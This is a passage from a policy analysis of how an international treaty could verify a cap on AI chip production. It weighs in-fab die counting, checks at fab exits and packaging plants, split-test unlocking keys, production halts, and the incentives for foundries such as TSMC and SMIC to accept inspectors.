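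| Fact | Who sees it | In what form | Cheating it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process recipe | The fab | Not disclosed | None, since the count doesn't use it |
| Wafers inside the fab | Visiting inspectors | Number of carriers, and lot codes from a random sample | Lots missing from the fab's records |
| Wafer starts and blank wafers delivered | An audit firm | Monthly figures, with only "consistent" or "inconsistent" passed on | Large numbers of unrecorded wafers |
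| Type of chip | A sealed imager | Match or no match with a registered design | AI dies disguised as phone dies |
| Good and scrapped dies | Sealed counters | Whether they add up to the dies tested | Dies that disappear during testing |
| Destruction of scrap | A sealed machine, checked by inspectors | Confirmation for each lot | Working dies declared as rejects |
| Packaged chips and memory used | Register staff | Totals and random serial numbers | Chips assembled without a record |
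| Customer's name | The audit firm | Released to investigators after an agreed trigger | Front companies |
| Where each chip goes | Register staff | Location, updated every 90 days | Diversion after sale |

Suppose an insider wants to steal one carrier of 25 wafers. If the fab has recorded the lot, the balance fails because its 1,575 dies never reach the counters. If the fab never recorded it, the theft is harder to detect. The audit firm would see a discrepancy of 25 wafers in 10,000, which could be an ordinary stock error, and inspectors opening carriers at random would probably miss a single lot. But the insider would still have to get the wafers out of the building, find a packaging line and obtain more than 5,000 stacks of memory without anyone recording them.

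These checks reinforce one another only if no single party can defeat them all. Samsung could coordinate false records for logic chips, memory and packaging, and so could a state that controlled all three. Inspectors would have to watch such a producer more closely than one that depends on foreign suppliers.

The audit firm poses the greatest risk to secrecy, because it could combine the wafer starts with published estimates of chip sales. It should have no other clients in the chip industry, which would rule out many of the largest firms. The design also depends on the imager, which still needs research. Until the imager exists, inspectors in fabs that make several kinds of chip would have to look at some wafers themselves.

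### Checks outside the cleanroom

A less intrusive scheme would check only the fab's exits, the packaging plants and the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Arms control offers a precedent for checking exits. Baker notes that inspectors monitored the perimeters of missile plants but could not go inside. A foundry would reveal almost none of its recipe under this scheme, although checks at packaging plants could expose TSMC's packaging methods, which are also valuable secrets.

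This scheme would also protect the yield better. Inspectors who counted 409,500 packaged chips but had no wafer figures couldn't calculate the yield. They wouldn't need wafer figures to check a cap on usable chips, because an AI die can't be used until it is packaged.

Inspectors could identify AI chips without entering a fab by checking the number of transistors in finished products, a criterion the American due diligence rule already uses.

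The main weakness of checks after fabrication is that a fab could stockpile bare dies. If the invented fab set aside 31,500 working dies a month, it would have 378,000 after a year. A state that left the agreement could then turn them into chips as fast as it could find memory and packaging, without waiting three months for new wafers. The draft treaty's cap on production is meant to prevent this kind of sudden break-out, so checks after fabrication would only partly serve the cap's purpose.

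Exits can also be hard to define. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that an overhead track carries wafers between two of SMIC's fabs, so the fabs form one continuous cleanroom. If inspectors watched only the doors of one building, SMIC could move undeclared wafers to the other over the track. Inspectors would have to treat both buildings as a single site.

Counting chips as they leave the fab also would not show whether they were going to the right customer. The dies that Huawei allegedly obtained through Sophgo left TSMC as ordinary orders, so even a perfect count would have included them all without revealing a problem.

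Another option is to make chips unusable until someone outside the factory unlocks them. *Secure Split-Test for preventing IC piracy by untrusted foundry and assembly* (Contreras, Rahman and Tehranipoor, 2013) proposed this to stop factories from secretly making extra chips. The designer checks the test results and supplies a key that makes the chip work properly. Under a treaty, the verifier could issue the keys and count them without seeing a wafer. The factory might ask for extra keys by claiming that some chips had failed, but each key would count against its allowance.

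The original scheme assumes that the designer wants to catch the foundry. Under a production cap, the two might cheat together, so the designer couldn't be the only one with the keys. The foundry also makes the lock, and could leave it out of some chips or weaken it. Keys would therefore be useful alongside inspections at packaging plants, but wouldn't replace them.

The best choice depends on what the agreement must prevent. Checks outside the cleanroom would suit an agreement meant mainly to track where new chips go, and governments could introduce these checks first. Preventing break-out would also require counting dies at the fab. Nuclear inspections expanded in a similar way, from research reactors to all declared nuclear facilities, and Baker considers this gradual approach important for winning acceptance.

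### Stopping production that nobody can monitor

Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues requires a plant to stop making AI chips if monitoring is "not feasible or implemented" there. The plant can resume once the technical body declares that acceptable measures are in place. Koopmanschap and Barten also propose a halt as the fallback if tracking fails, and think it is feasible because so few plants are involved.

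The rule would greatly change a foundry's incentives, because refusing inspection would otherwise cost it nothing. Under the rule, the hypothetical fab would lose $150 million in sales for every month it stood idle, more than a leaked yield figure would cost it in a year. It might recover some of this by making phone chips, but it would still have a strong reason to propose a workable check instead of simply citing secrecy.

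The foundry would also have little power to refuse excessive demands, because the draft gives the United States and China each a veto over the technical body's decisions. China could block a declaration that monitoring at TSMC was acceptable, and the United States could do the same for SMIC. Either could demand extra information in return for its approval. To limit this, the agreement could list acceptable measures in advance and let a plant that had adopted them continue production unless both governments objected.

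A sudden halt would also waste the work already done on unfinished wafers. The hypothetical fab has 30,000 of them, which would be worth $450 million once complete. A better rule would let the fab finish them and hold them in a sealed store while the two sides negotiated.

The threat may not be very credible against TSMC. American companies design most of the AI chips it makes, so a halt would hurt them almost at once, and the United States would be tempted to declare weak monitoring acceptable. SMIC would be an easier target because far fewer foreign companies depend on its chips, so China might see the rule as one-sided.

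Scher and colleagues consider a complete ban on new AI chips as a fallback, but acknowledge that someone would still have to inspect the plants to check that they were making only other kinds. A ban would be easier to verify than a cap, though, because a single AI die would be a violation, so inspectors could ignore yields and check only the type of chip.

### Reciprocity, compensation and market access

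Governments could also make inspection more attractive. Countries without nuclear weapons once feared that IAEA inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. According to Baker, the nuclear-armed states' offer to accept inspections of their own commercial plants was reportedly critical. For chips, the United States could open Intel's fabs and TSMC's plants in Arizona to inspectors on the same terms it wanted for SMIC.

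Equal treatment would reassure foundries that their competitors bore the same burden of inspections, but some would still have more to lose. TSMC has the most advanced processes, so its secrets are worth more to SMIC than SMIC's are to TSMC. Technical leaders in nuclear negotiations also worried more about exposing secrets, and Japan argued for especially strict rules against disclosure by inspectors. TSMC could reasonably ask for stronger protections than its competitors needed, as long as every foundry could use them.

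Compensating a foundry for leaks would cost far less than compensating it for lost sales. If a cap reduced the invented fab's output by 20%, the fab would lose $360 million in sales a year, 200 times the average annual cost of a leaked yield. A foundry that accepted payment for leaks but still opposed the agreement would probably be objecting to the cap. But money might not satisfy Taiwan's government, because it values TSMC's technical lead for national security.

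Access to customers and machines may be a stronger incentive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose member states would keep production of the latest chips among themselves and restrict access for everyone else. Similarly, the draft by Scher and colleagues would normally allow sales of AI chips between members and block sales to outsiders.

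The draft sets stricter rules for chip-making machines. The whole executive council would have to agree even to sales between members, and it would weigh the risk that the buyer might later leave the treaty. This gives SMIC less reason to cooperate, because the United States could still stop it from buying advanced machines after it had accepted inspectors. A firmer promise of specific tools or spare parts in return for inspections would give SMIC more reason to cooperate, but the United States would have to relax some of its export controls.

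TSMC's ability to buy chipmaking machines would depend on how the agreement treats Taiwan. The draft presumes that companies outside member states can't buy AI chips or the machines to make them. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement without signing it, as it does with nuclear inspections. But unless the agreement also gave Taiwan a member's trading rights, TSMC could accept all inspections and still be unable to buy lithography machines from ASML.
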